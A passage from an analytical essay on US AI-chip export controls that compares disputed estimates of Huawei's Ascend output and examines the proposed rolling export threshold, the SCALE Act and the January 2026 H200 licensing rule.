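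In 2002 the State and Defense Departments still disagreed about how much clusters mattered. The State Department held that they made export control impossible, while the Defense Department had concluded in an October 2001 analysis that a cluster was not comparable to a single fast machine. Each position was right for some tasks. GAO added that a home-made cluster could be harder to run than to build, so a higher ceiling would spare countries of concern that difficulty. Meanwhile, the Congressional Research Service's *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* counted clusters of easily available workstations or personal computers as high performance computers.

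Goodman and colleagues had proposed replacing the single rating with a profile that also covered memory, connections between processors, size and reliability. A fast computer with too little memory might then be freely exportable. The profile would have tracked usefulness better, but it would have been harder to apply and required much better information about military tasks than officials had. Designers of today's limits on AI chips face a similar trade-off. By 2002 government and industry both considered MTOPS outdated, but the Commerce Department said it needed a change in the law to replace the measure. The department replaced it in 2006 with another single measure of processing speed.

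## Disputed estimates of Huawei's AI chip output

In the 1990s, American export officials mostly needed to know how fast a computer China could obtain. For the chips that train and run AI models, they also need to know how many China can obtain, because training the largest models takes tens of thousands of chips working together. In October 2022, the United States banned sales of the most powerful AI chips to China. Nvidia, the American company that leads the market, argues that the ban hands its Chinese business to Huawei, the electronics company whose Ascend chips are the main domestic alternative. Supporters of the ban reply that Huawei's chips are too few and too weak to replace Nvidia's. Huawei's yearly output is hidden, and published estimates for 2025 ranged from 200,000 to 1 million chips.

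The dispute has already affected policy. In December 2025 the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to China. Chris McGuire writes in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that the decision came partly from concern that Huawei was becoming a serious competitor. McGuire, a former national security official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, helped design the chip controls and thinks the concern is mistaken.

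Outsiders cannot look up how many AI chips Huawei produces. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its chip data explains that most chip companies do not disclose exact sales, though Nvidia discloses more than the others. Huawei has a further reason for secrecy because it got some of its parts by evading American rules, buying about $500 million worth of silicon from TSMC, the leading Taiwanese chipmaker, through the Chinese company Sophgo.

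### What the estimates count

A die is the piece of silicon that does the calculating. The Ascend 910C, Huawei's best chip of 2025, combines two dies with stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that supply them with data. Dies can't be used without memory, so the number of dies can be far higher than the number of finished chips.

*Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), a report from the research firm SemiAnalysis, says that TSMC made more than 2.9 million Ascend dies for Huawei. Each 910C chip uses two dies, so that is enough for about 1.45 million 910Cs. In a report it gave the US government in 2025, which The Wire China has reviewed, Nvidia cited a stockpile of 2 to 3 million TSMC-made "chips". This is probably the same stockpile, in which case calling the dies chips made it look about twice as large.

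Capacity is what a factory could make if nothing else ran short. Patel and colleagues expected SMIC, Huawei's main manufacturer in China, to make enough dies in 2025 for 1 million 910Cs and almost half a million older 910Bs. But they forecast that Huawei would ship only 805,000 chips, because it would not have enough memory to finish the rest. McGuire gives SemiAnalysis's forecast for 2025 as 1.5 million dies and only 200,000 to 300,000 finished chips. The closest figure in SemiAnalysis's September report is 250,000 to 300,000, but that is for 2026 and assumes that Huawei uses only Chinese memory. McGuire may have used a different SemiAnalysis publication, or may have given the 2026 forecast as the one for 2025.

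Timing also causes confusion. JP Morgan estimates that an Ascend takes about eight months to go from raw wafer to finished chip, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects 12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*. At that pace, chips that SMIC starts making in the summer ship the next year.

Finally, chips differ in computing power. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a chip from 2022, so a chip half as fast counts as 0.5. McGuire compares chips by total processing performance (TPP), the measure of computing speed in US export rules. Both measures use the manufacturer's specifications, and real performance can be lower. The 910C has about 80% of an H200's TPP, but the Chinese AI company DeepSeek found that it performed only about 60% as well as an H100, which is similar to the H200 but has slower memory.

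### The estimates for 2025

The lowest estimate came from the US Commerce Department, which administers the export controls. In June 2025 a congressman asked Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees them, whether the commerce secretary's recent figure of 200,000 covered Huawei or all of China. Kessler replied that Huawei's Ascend "production capacity" for the year would be at or below 200,000, according to Wccftech's *China’s Huawei Can Make 200,000 Advanced AI Chips In 2025 At Most*. After the year ended, the market research firm IDC counted about 812,000 Huawei chips shipped in China, according to The Decoder's *Chinese chipmakers now control 41 percent of China's AI accelerator market*. Epoch AI, a research institute, later estimated that Huawei had produced 800,000.

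The last column of the table puts the estimates on a common scale. It starts from McGuire's calculation that 800,000 910Cs would have 5.3% of the computing power of all the chips Nvidia made in 2025, and treats every Huawei chip as a 910C.

| Source | Date | Estimate for 2025 | What it counts | Interest | Share of Nvidia's computing power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce Department | June 2025 | 200,000 or fewer | capacity to produce Ascends | runs the export controls | 1.3% |
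| Patel and colleagues | September 2025 | 805,000 | Ascends shipped | sell research, want tighter controls on memory | 5.3% |
| McGuire, median case | December 2025 | 400,000 | 910Cs produced | helped design the controls, wants to keep them | 2.7% |
| McGuire, high case | December 2025 | 800,000 | 910Cs produced | as above | 5.3% |
| Nvidia | 2025 | 1 million | Huawei AI chips sold | wanted permission to sell to China | 6.6% |
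| IDC | 2026 | about 812,000 | Huawei AI chips shipped in China | sells market research | 5.4% |
| Epoch AI | September 2026 | 800,000 | Ascends produced | no chips to sell | 5.3% |

McGuire described his high case as double the highest public estimates, but SemiAnalysis's main forecast, published three months earlier, was almost the same. McGuire's 800,000 chips are all 910Cs, while SemiAnalysis's 805,000 include 653,000 910Cs and about 152,000 others, presumably 910Bs. If a 910B is worth half a 910C, SemiAnalysis's total equals about 729,000 910Cs, or 9% less than McGuire's. Actual output turned out to be roughly 800,000, so a reader who treated that figure as the upper limit of what was plausible would have been misled.

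Three of the later figures are within 2% of each other, but they are not all independent. Epoch AI takes several of its inputs on Chinese memory from SemiAnalysis, so their estimates partly share a source, much as the Admiralty's informants in 1909 had all looked at the same shipyards. IDC's count of shipments is probably better evidence.

The Commerce Department's figure of 200,000 chips, given by Kessler, looks the least accurate. IDC put Huawei's shipments at more than 300,000 in the first half of 2025 alone. Kessler's best defence is that he was describing production capacity, and many of the chips Huawei shipped contained dies that TSMC had already made. McGuire raises the possibility that few or none of the 910Bs and 910Cs came from SMIC. But Patel and colleagues estimate SMIC's output at several times 200,000. Even if Kessler was right about capacity, his figure was a poor guide to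 how many chips Chinese companies were about to receive.

### Who gained from which number

Nvidia had the most obvious commercial interest in a high figure, because a strong Huawei made the ban look pointless. Yet its estimate of 1 million chips was only about 23% above IDC's later count. The Commerce Department's figure was about 75% below that count, and McGuire's median case was about 50% below it. Nvidia had done no modelling of its own. It cited SemiAnalysis, Wall Street firms and a think tank, so it could choose among their estimates.

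Nvidia's conclusion was much worse than its estimate of the number of chips. It told the government that Huawei's stockpile and SMIC's growth gave Huawei "the flexibility to satisfy global AI chip demand", without mentioning that Huawei's chips were far weaker than Nvidia's. Gregory Allen, an export-control specialist who supports the controls, objected that having many chips is not the same as being competitive. Lennart Heim, an independent researcher, asked why Huawei would have gone to TSMC if it could make that many chips itself. In this case, the biased choice to measure output in chips rather than computing power would have misled officials more than a biased count of the chips.

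The Commerce Department would gain from a low figure because it would suggest that its controls work. But Kessler also warned Congress against "a false sense of security", according to Bloomberg Law's *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025* (2025), which an official who only wanted to reassure people would not say. McGuire also had reason to prefer a low figure. He sensibly guarded against this by repeating his calculation with twice as many Huawei chips, and his conclusion held. SemiAnalysis wants tighter controls on memory, which fits its account of Huawei as dependent on a supply of foreign memory that would soon run out. These interests do not prove that anyone distorted an estimate.

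### Counting by the scarcest part

Huawei cannot finish more chips than its scarcest part allows, so an analyst who knows the supply of each part can estimate output without seeing the factory's accounts. The Admiralty could have used a similar check in 1909. Its informants had counted the keels of German battleships, but late deliveries of armour plate were delaying the ships.

Epoch AI judges that memory is the scarcest part in 2026, and it estimates production separately for each source of memory. The table below lists its chip counts, and the last column converts them to H100-equivalents, at about 0.5 for each chip in the new 950 series and 0.8 for each 910C.

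| Chip | Memory | Chips in 2026 | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | slower, more plentiful memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 | about 380,000 |
| 910C | foreign HBM, stockpiled in 2024 or smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 | about 340,000 |
| 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | about 120,000 |
| 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 | about 40,000 |
| Total | | 1.5 million | 880,000 |

Half of the total, 750,000 chips, is Huawei's reported plan for the 950PR rather than an estimate based on memory supply. Epoch AI checked only that CXMT, China's largest memory maker, could supply enough of the slower memory the chip uses.

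The second row starts with the roughly 13 million 16-gigabyte stacks of foreign HBM that Chinese firms accumulated before American controls took effect. Epoch AI assumes that 80% of this memory, or about 166 million gigabytes, went to Huawei. It estimates that Huawei made 300,000 910Bs and 610,000 910Cs in late 2024 and 2025. If one chip in five fails during assembly, those chips used about 122 million gigabytes. The remaining 45 million gigabytes or so are enough for 280,000 more 910Cs, at 128 gigabytes each and with the same failure rate. Memory smuggled in 2025 left more of the stockpile unused, which adds another 150,000 910Cs.

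The leftover stock is the difference between two large numbers, so a small error in either has a big effect on it. The estimate of 280,000 would fall to 150,000 if Huawei received 70% of the stockpile and rise to 410,000 if it received 90%. Estimates for successive years are also linked, because every extra chip Huawei built from the stockpile in 2025 leaves less memory for 2026.

Epoch AI bases its figure of 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM on SemiAnalysis's forecast that CXMT will expand from 5,000 HBM wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 at the end of 2026. Epoch AI also assumes that Huawei gets three quarters of the output, that a smaller company adds another 10%, and that a wafer takes five months to end up in a finished chip.

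The estimate of smuggled memory is the weakest part of the calculation. Analysts noticed sharp rises in revenue at two distributors of Samsung memory and suspect that restricted HBM explains them. Epoch AI counts the excess revenue as sales of smuggled HBM, converts it to gigabytes at an assumed price of $15 each, and attributes 80% of that memory to Huawei. It calls this estimate highly speculative, though smuggled memory accounts for only about 5% of the chips.

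Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make 5.9 million chips in 2026, equal to 23 million H100s in computing power. Huawei's 880,000 H100 equivalents are a little under 4% of that, and at most about 6% at the extremes of Epoch AI's uncertainty ranges. Somala and Bye (2026) explain in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* that Huawei makes about a quarter as many chips, each about a seventh as powerful, giving it roughly 1/25 of Nvidia's computing power.

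A newer count is consistent with the 1.5 million. *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap, report finds* (Baptista and Pan, October 2026) reports IDC's finding that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of the year. To reach 1.5 million, Huawei would need to ship about 930,000 in the second half, an increase of 62%. This is plausible, because IDC's figures for 2025 show that Huawei shipped up to 70% more in the second half than in the first.

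Counting the scarcest part can also fail when the manufacturer finds a way to do without it. Patel and colleagues predicted in 2025 that Huawei could not make even 1 million Ascends in 2026 without more foreign HBM. They recognized that Huawei could use slower memory, but thought this unsuitable for leading models and large-scale use. Ten days after their report, Huawei published a roadmap that already included the 950PR, which uses slower memory and is meant for the stage of running a model in which memory speed matters least. The report's forecast of Chinese HBM has held up well. It was enough for 250,000 to 300,000 chips, close to Epoch AI's figure of 240,000. But Huawei had shipped almost twice that many chips by June.

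### A conclusion that survives the dispute

A disputed figure does not affect a decision if the same choice is best across the whole disputed range. The estimates of Huawei's 2025 chip output differ fivefold, but even the highest gives Huawei less than 7% of Nvidia's computing power. To match Nvidia that year, Huawei would have needed about 15 million 910Cs, which is 15 times Nvidia's estimate of Huawei's output. An official who wanted to know whether Huawei could soon replace Nvidia worldwide did not need to know which estimate was right. The 1960 dispute over Soviet missiles did matter, because the higher estimates implied an emergency and the Army and Navy's low estimate did not.

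Changing the unit of measurement makes Huawei look better or worse but does not overturn the result. The gap per chip depends partly on how precisely the chips store numbers. According to Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, it takes about three 910Cs, or about five of the new 950s, to match one of Nvidia's Blackwell chips at full precision. In the least precise format, which Nvidia's newest chips are built to exploit, a 950 is about a seventh as fast as the B300, a Blackwell chip.

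H100-equivalents can also undervalue chips with fast memory, which often matters more for running a model than for training it. The H20, which Nvidia designed for China, has about 15% of the H200's computing speed, but ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* describes it as arguably better than an H100 for running models. Epoch AI therefore also compared Huawei with Nvidia by memory speed, counting only the Ascends that Huawei could build with Chinese HBM. Huawei's output in 2028 would be about 1% of Nvidia's by computing speed and 3.2% by memory speed.

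The forecasts for later years are less certain, but they put Huawei far behind Nvidia. Epoch AI calculates that if Huawei smuggled ten times as much HBM in 2028 as Chinese suppliers could give it, its output would still be about 11% of Nvidia's. Under an optimistic assumption about Chinese memory factories, Huawei's output in 2030 would be 12% to 18% of Nvidia's output in 2028. Epoch AI doubts that China will have its own advanced chipmaking machines before 2030, but an earlier breakthrough could make these forecasts wrong.

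### Questions on which the number still matters

Huawei's output may be enough for particular purposes even if it is a small share of Nvidia's. McGuire puts the largest data centre operating in December 2025 at about 275,000 H200s. On paper, Huawei's output for 2026 would fill more than three data centres of that size. Using the chips together is harder. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek could not complete a training run on Huawei's Ascend chips, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia's.

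Computing power is also an imperfect guide to how good a country's AI models are. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that the United States has about 16 times as much computing power for training as China, yet leading Chinese models are only about six and a half months behind, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*. The institute attributes the small gap partly to Chinese companies training their models on the outputs of other models, including American ones.

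The output figure also cannot settle whether the controls are wise. In June 2026, Feith, a former Trump administration official, argued to a Senate committee for keeping and tightening them, citing as evidence an estimate that Huawei would have 1% to 2% of American output (*AI and the American Dream*, Feith 2026). Low output suggests that the controls are slowing Huawei now, but opponents argue that they also push Chinese companies to develop their own technology. A count for 2025 or 2026 is weak evidence of how that will turn out.

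The disputed count matters most for judging whether Huawei can meet China's own demand. IDC counted about 4 million AI chips shipped in China in 2025. The Commerce Department's estimate of 200,000 Huawei chips would be 5% of that market, and Nvidia's estimate of 1 million would be 25%. IDC put Huawei's share of the market in the first half of 2026 at 28% and Nvidia's at 34%.

Nvidia and Huawei describe the Chinese market quite differently. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has said that its share in China has fallen to zero, a claim that helps his case for looser rules. Eric Xu, a leader of Huawei, said in autumn 2026 that Ascends were already outselling Nvidia's chips there, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei*. The difference from IDC's figures may be partly due to timing or to which products each source counts. IDC did not say whether its Nvidia figure included smuggled chips.

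Xu also admitted that Huawei lacks the capacity to satisfy even Chinese customers, which is more convincing because it does not help him sell chips. TrendForce's *2026 China AI Chip Industry* finds that the gap between China's demand for computing power and its supply is widening. Huawei's shortfall cannot be measured from sales figures, because Beijing requires companies to seek approval before importing Nvidia's chips, and some may be buying Ascends only because they cannot get anything else. An official predicting when Huawei could supply China alone would still have to choose among the output estimates, and would also have to estimate what Chinese companies would buy if they had a free choice.

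## Export limits tied to the chips China can make

In the summer of 2025 John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on China, proposed an export limit that would change with the chips China can make. To set the limit, officials would have to estimate the kind of figure that outsiders dispute for Huawei.

Moolenaar raised the idea in a letter of 18 July, during the argument over whether Nvidia should resume selling its H20 chip to China. According to Nextgov's *Resuming NVIDIA’s AI chip sales to China could weaken US leadership* (2025), he wanted a "floating technical benchmark" slightly above current Chinese capability, instead of one based on American capability. He set out the details on 25 August in a second letter to Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary (House Select Committee on the CCP, 2025).

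Moolenaar called the proposal a rolling technical threshold. American companies could sell China only chips that were at most marginally better than the best chip China can make at home on a commercial scale. China's total computing power, from domestic and imported chips, would also have to stay at or below 10% of America's. The cap is there to prevent what he called "death by a thousand sub-threshold chips", since a buyer can make up for weak chips by buying more of them.

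The per-chip limit would use four measures that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control office, already applied: total processing performance (TPP), performance density (computing speed for a given area of silicon), interconnect speed (how fast a chip exchanges data with other chips) and memory bandwidth (how fast it can read its memory). Together they describe a chip's capabilities better than the MTOPS rating used in the 1990s.

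The letter gave no numbers for a marginal improvement or a commercial scale. Moolenaar supplied both in April 2026 in a bill, the US House of Representatives' *Semiconductor Controls Adjusted to Limit Exports Act* (2026), or SCALE Act. The limit could be no higher than 110% of the performance of the best qualifying Chinese chip. To qualify, a chip would have to be in sustained production at a volume that could meet 25% of yearly demand for AI hardware in China and the other countries the bill covers. The bill also cut the cap on total computing power from 10% to 5%.

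### When the estimate is doubtful

Moolenaar's letter relied on a yearly assessment of China's chips that the intelligence agencies had medium or high confidence in. He did not say what should happen if their confidence was low. The Commerce Department could keep the previous year's limit, use the lowest credible estimate or stop sales altogether, with very different results. The SCALE Act has no confidence requirement, so it would set the limit from each year's assessment however unsure the agencies were.

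Requiring high confidence would not solve this problem. Intelligence agencies use "high confidence" to describe how good their evidence is, and good evidence can still leave a wide range of possible values. They might be highly confident that Huawei makes between 200,000 and 800,000 chips a year without knowing whether any one model passes the 25% test.

Under that test, whether China can buy any American chips could depend on how officials define a chip model. IDC's figures for the first half of 2026 imply that China buys about 4.1 million AI chips a year, so a model would need production of just over 1 million to pass. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 750,000 of its 950PR chips in 2026 and 320,000 of its 950DTs. Neither passes alone, but their combined total of 1.07 million just does. The two share the same computing die and differ mainly in memory. If officials treated them as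 one model, China could buy American chips up to 10% better, but otherwise it could buy none. Sales also understate demand when buyers can't get all the chips they want, so the requirement may be higher.

The bill counts only chips physically made in China, so the limit also depends on whether China makes the 910C itself at sufficient scale. Suppose, using invented numbers, that late in 2025 officials gave a probability of 0.5 that it did, 0.2 that it made only the older 910B at that scale, and 0.3 that it made neither. The corresponding limits would be about 13,900 TPP, 7,000 TPP and a complete ban, respectively.

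The same intelligence can lead to different limits, depending on how harmful each kind of error is. If wrongly allowing a unit of performance does three times as much harm as wrongly blocking one, the newsvendor fraction is 0.25 and the rule gives a ban. If the two errors are equally harmful, it gives a limit of 7,000, and if wrongly blocking a unit does three times as much harm as wrongly allowing one, it gives 13,900.

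Under the SCALE Act, an overestimate could also last for years. The limit could not fall from one year to the next unless the commerce secretary told Congress in writing that a specific security threat required it. If officials set the limit at 13,900 TPP because they believed China was making the 910C, then learned that its best home-made chip was the 950, at 8,000 TPP, the limit would normally stay 74% above the 950. A stable limit is convenient for exporters, but this one would correct only underestimates automatically.

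### What officials believed about Huawei

On 8 December 2025 the Trump administration announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a much stronger chip than the H20. Moolenaar objected four days later in a letter, published by the House Select Committee on China (2025), that quotes a Bloomberg report on the officials' reasoning. According to the report, they had focused on Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, which links 384 Ascend chips, and found that it performed as well as Nvidia's NVL72, which links 72 of the more advanced Blackwell chips. They also considered estimates that Huawei's capacity to make the 910C would rise to "a few million" in 2026.

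Moolenaar accepted that the CloudMatrix could outperform the Nvidia system on a single-system benchmark, but said it used more than five times as many chips. He argued that total computing power was the better comparison because China is short of chips. McGuire makes the same point with production figures. Even on his most generous assumptions, Huawei would make fewer than 5,000 CloudMatrix systems by 2027, while Nvidia would make almost 300,000 comparable ones.

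Moolenaar also cited the analysis firm TechInsights, which had found that the 910C's main components came from TSMC in Taiwan and from Samsung and SK Hynix in South Korea. The chip was therefore poor evidence of what China could make by itself. He went too far in suggesting that China might not manage domestic production at scale "or even at all", because Huawei was shipping large numbers of newer Ascends by mid-2026. But he was right about the quantity of 910Cs, of which Epoch AI expects only about 430,000 in 2026.

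The government's published and reported figures were far apart. In his August letter, Moolenaar cited the Commerce Department's figure of at most 200,000 Huawei chips for 2025. By December, White House officials reportedly expected capacity of a few million the following year. Outside experts also disagree. AEI's *The Lithography Loophole* (2026) concludes that China's machines for printing chips can almost certainly produce millions of high-end dies in 2026, though the number of finished chips could be much lower. AEI uses its high figure to argue for tighter controls on chipmaking machines, whereas White House officials had used a high figure to help justify selling chips.

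Even on the favourable view of Huawei, Moolenaar's proposal would not have allowed sales of the H200. On paper, the H200 is about 25% faster than the 910C and has 50% more memory bandwidth, well beyond a 10% margin. The officials' comparison implied a higher limit because it looked at whole systems rather than single chips. If limits were set this way, a country could raise the limit on each chip it imports by linking more of its own weaker chips.

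Moolenaar asked Lutnick for a briefing on the evidence by 15 January 2026. The new export rule took effect that day.

### A limit fitted to American products

BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) covers chips below 21,000 TPP with less than 6,500 gigabytes a second of memory bandwidth. BIS used to presume it would refuse licences to export such chips to China, but it now considers each application on its merits, provided the chip was already on sale in the United States when the rule appeared. Examples in the rule include the H200 and AMD's MI325X.

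TPP is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. The Ascend 950 performs 1,000 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 8,000. The table's American figures come from the makers' specifications, and its Huawei figures come from Epoch AI and from McGuire's comparison of the 910C with the H200.

| | TPP | Memory bandwidth (gigabytes a second) |
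|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 2,400 | 4,000 |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,800 | 4,800 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,900 | 6,000 |
| **January 2026 limit** | **21,000** | **6,500** |
| Huawei 910C | 12,600 | 3,200 |
| Huawei 950PR | 8,000 | 1,600 |
| Huawei 950DT | 8,000 | 4,000 |
| **110% of the 910C** | **13,900** | **3,500** |

The TPP limit is less than 1% above the MI325X's TPP and 67% above the 910C's. The memory bandwidth limit is 8% above the MI325X's bandwidth and about twice the 910C's. BIS evidently chose limits that would allow exports of two particular American products. The rule contains no estimate of what Chinese companies can make.

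The rolling threshold would have been far stricter. If a chip had to stay within the threshold on every measure, it might even have blocked the H20, which is slow but has over 110% of the 910C's memory bandwidth. According to Huawei's roadmap, its first chip to surpass the H200 will be the Ascend 960, due at the end of 2027. Huawei plans to double performance with each of its next two generations, so the 960 should reach about 16,000 TPP and the 970, due in late 2028, about 32,000. A rolling threshold would therefore have allowed exports of the H200 in about 2028 and the MI325X a year or so later.

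The January rule also caps how much of each product a seller may ship to China. Measured by total computing performance, these shipments may not exceed 50% of what the seller has shipped of the same product to American customers since its launch. China's own chip output does not affect the cap. Exporters must also certify that their Chinese sales will not delay American orders or take factory capacity from chips for American users.

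A fixed limit has the advantage of being easier to check. An independent American laboratory must test samples from every shipment, and it can measure a chip's speed and memory directly. No laboratory test can show whether a Chinese chip is in production at commercial scale. A fixed limit avoids the need for that disputed estimate, but it doesn't account for which chips China can make.

### Working the 10% cap

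Moolenaar's original cap would allow China to import roughly 1.4 million H200s, based on Epoch AI's 2026 figures. Epoch expects Nvidia to produce computing power equal to 23 million H100s, and 10% of that is 2.3 million. Subtracting Huawei's expected output of 880,000 H100-equivalents leaves about 1.4 million for imports. The count is the same in H200s because an H200 has the same TPP as an H100.

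At the extreme of Epoch AI's uncertainty ranges, Huawei's output would be 6% of Nvidia's, or 1.38 million H100-equivalents, which would reduce the room for imports to about 0.9 million. The next table adds the SCALE Act's 5% cap.

| Cap | Room if Huawei makes 880,000 | Room if Huawei makes 1.38 million |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of Nvidia's output | 1.4 million | 0.9 million |
| 5% of Nvidia's output | 270,000 | none |

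Uncertainty about Huawei reduces the allowance by a third under a 10% cap, and determines whether there is any allowance under a 5% cap. The Chinese total is harder to observe than the American one, and at 10% the allowance is ten times as sensitive to errors in it. An extra 100,000 H100-equivalents in the Chinese total removes 100,000 from the allowance, but it takes an extra 1 million in the American total to add 100,000.

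One of the main simplifications in this calculation is that it uses one year's output, whereas the cap would apply to all the computing power each country has. In his December letter, Moolenaar put America's share of the world's AI computing power at about 75%. If that is right, China would already be over the cap if it held more than 7.5% of the world total, which is less than a third of everything outside the United States. The cap might therefore allow no imports at all.

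It also uses Nvidia to stand for the United States. This overstates the American total by including the many chips Nvidia sells to other countries, but understates it by leaving out computing power from Google, Amazon and AMD. Using Huawei to stand for China more clearly makes the Chinese total too low. Chinese chipmakers had 41% of their home market in 2025 by IDC's count, and Huawei accounted for about half of that. If the others supplied as much computing power as Huawei in 2026, the room under the 10% cap would shrink from 1.4 million to about 0.5 million.

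### Selling just above the rival

Supporters of selling China chips slightly better than its own argue that Chinese companies will prefer them and keep writing their software for American hardware. Moving to Huawei's chips would then mean reworking that software, and Huawei would have fewer customers to pay for better designs. A stated aim of the SCALE Act is "crowding out" foreign adversaries' domestic markets. American companies could also spend the money from these sales on research. According to McGuire, Nvidia earned 20–25% of its revenue in China before the controls.

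Officials defended the H200 sales on similar grounds. Jeffrey Kessler of the Commerce Department said that selling the chip under controlled conditions would strengthen "the American technology ecosystem", according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). But this argument sets no limit on how good the exported chips can be, since a better chip would attract customers even more strongly. Moolenaar's margin would provide that limit. He warned Lutnick that even moderately better chips would directly undermine American AI developers and cloud companies.

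The main objection is that every chip sold adds to China's computing power. An American chip displaces a Huawei chip only if Huawei has chips it can't sell, but in 2026 Huawei could not meet demand, so a Chinese company could buy from both. Filling the 10% cap would multiply China's supply for the year by 2.6, from 880,000 to 2.3 million H100-equivalents, even though no single imported chip was much better than Huawei's. McGuire calculates that 3 million H200s would give China more computing power in 2026 than it could make in any year before 2028 or 2029. Adding Huawei's output would bring the total to about 17% of Nvidia's, compared with the cap of 10%.

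Chinese dependence on American chips would become more plausible if Huawei had spare capacity, because each American sale might then take an order from Huawei. But by then China would be better able to do without American chips if a political dispute cut them off. The policy also requires Beijing's cooperation, because Beijing can refuse the imports if it wants Chinese companies to use domestic chips.

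### How a rival could move the limit

Tying the export limit to the best chip China can make gives China a reason to influence the estimate of that chip. If China wants better American chips, it gains by making its own look better, or easier to mass-produce, than it is. Khrushchev's boasts about missiles led the United States to build more missiles, whereas a successful boast about chips would lead it to sell China better ones.

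The SCALE Act blocks the easiest ways to inflate the measure of what China can make. It doesn't count prototypes, small demonstration batches, or chips that a Chinese company designed but had made abroad. Chips made with Taiwanese dies would also be excluded if officials could identify them, which took a teardown for the 910C.

China could still influence the 25% test in more expensive ways. Huawei could put most of its capacity into one flagship model to get it past the test, even if several models would serve its customers better. Beijing could also discourage purchases, which would lower measured demand and therefore the number of chips needed to reach 25%. The commerce secretary, who would estimate that demand, would have to judge what companies would buy if they were free to.

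The cap on total computing power partly offsets the incentive to exaggerate. Claiming that Huawei makes more chips could help a better model qualify for export, but it would leave less room for imports. If Huawei convinced American officials that it was making 2 million H100-equivalents in 2026, the room under the 10% cap would fall from 1.4 million to 300,000. The cap is only a partial check, because China could exaggerate the quality of one model, or shift production towards it, without changing the total very much.

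There is no good evidence that China manipulated the estimates behind the H200 decision. The CloudMatrix was a real product, and officials could have counted its chips. Moolenaar wrote that Huawei had been quick to present the 910C as a genuine competitor to Nvidia's chips, but the headline of the news report he cited reports the Huawei chief executive's claim that America exaggerated the company's achievements. American companies can also try to influence the estimates, and Nvidia had told the government that Huawei's output was high while seeking permission to sell to China.

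### Licences and shipments in 2026

The only figure available for total licences comes from a gossip outlet, Radar Online. Its *Republican Congressman Sounds Alarm Over Trump's Nvidia Chip Sales* (2026) reports that records released by Brian Mast, chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, show approvals for 879,868 advanced AI chips between December 2025 and May 2026. Its similarity to Huawei's expected output in H100-equivalents is a coincidence. The figure is plausible because Washington had approved ten Chinese buyers, and James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, puts each company's allowance at up to 100,000 chips. Deliveries on that scale would have fitted under the 10% cap in the calculation above, but not the 5% cap.

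Far fewer chips reached Chinese companies. In July 2026 Kessler told Congress that there had been "minimal exports" of H200s, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). By August Beijing was approving imports case by case, and most of the chips the United States allowed each company had to stay outside the mainland. Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China* cites reports that several large internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s by November, and that about 600,000 more were held in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports.

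Nvidia reported $2.4 billion in sales to China of licensed chips from the H200's generation for the quarter ending in late October. That is hard to reconcile with a count of 600,000 chips in Hong Kong, which would be worth $12 billion even at an assumed $20,000 each. Nvidia or its distributors may still have owned most of them, or the count may be wrong. On 17 November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping these chips to China but gave no reason, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*.

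McGuire called China's earlier refusal of the H20 "almost certainly a negotiating tactic" to win access to better chips. Beijing then won access to the H200 and restricted that too. It may have been holding out for Blackwell chips, or it may simply have wanted to protect Huawei's market. If it was protecting Huawei, an American limit just above the level of China's own chips would have done little to make China dependent on American ones, because Beijing would have turned away the weaker chips as well.

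Two days after Nvidia's announcement, the Commerce Department began to restrict Chinese companies' use of American chips in foreign data centres. According to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), exporters need a licence if a data centre will give such companies access to a total of more than 12 million TPP, equivalent to about 750 H200s. A Chinese customer can reach this fixed total with a few hundred of Nvidia's best chips. Moolenaar had wanted remote access to follow the same per-chip threshold as sales.

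The SCALE Act made little progress. In June, AIP's *Semiconductor Controls Adjusted to Limit Exports (SCALE) Act of 2026* (2026) listed no co-sponsors and no action since the bill's introduction. Congress took up three other bills, which gained support in November after a scandal over the Nvidia chief executive's relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company accused of helping to supply China with restricted chips. Both parties demanded stricter controls because of the scandal (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026), not because of a new estimate of Chinese chipmaking.

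Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that by early December congressional leaders had agreed to attach the three bills to the annual defence bill, which Congress had not yet passed. The Chip Security Act would require a way to track the location or inventory of exported advanced chips. The Match Act would press allies to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China and, after a period of negotiation, would have Washington impose controls on foreign companies. The AI Overwatch Act would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, so its limit, like the one in the January rule, is defined by a generation of American products.

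## Legal thresholds for training compute

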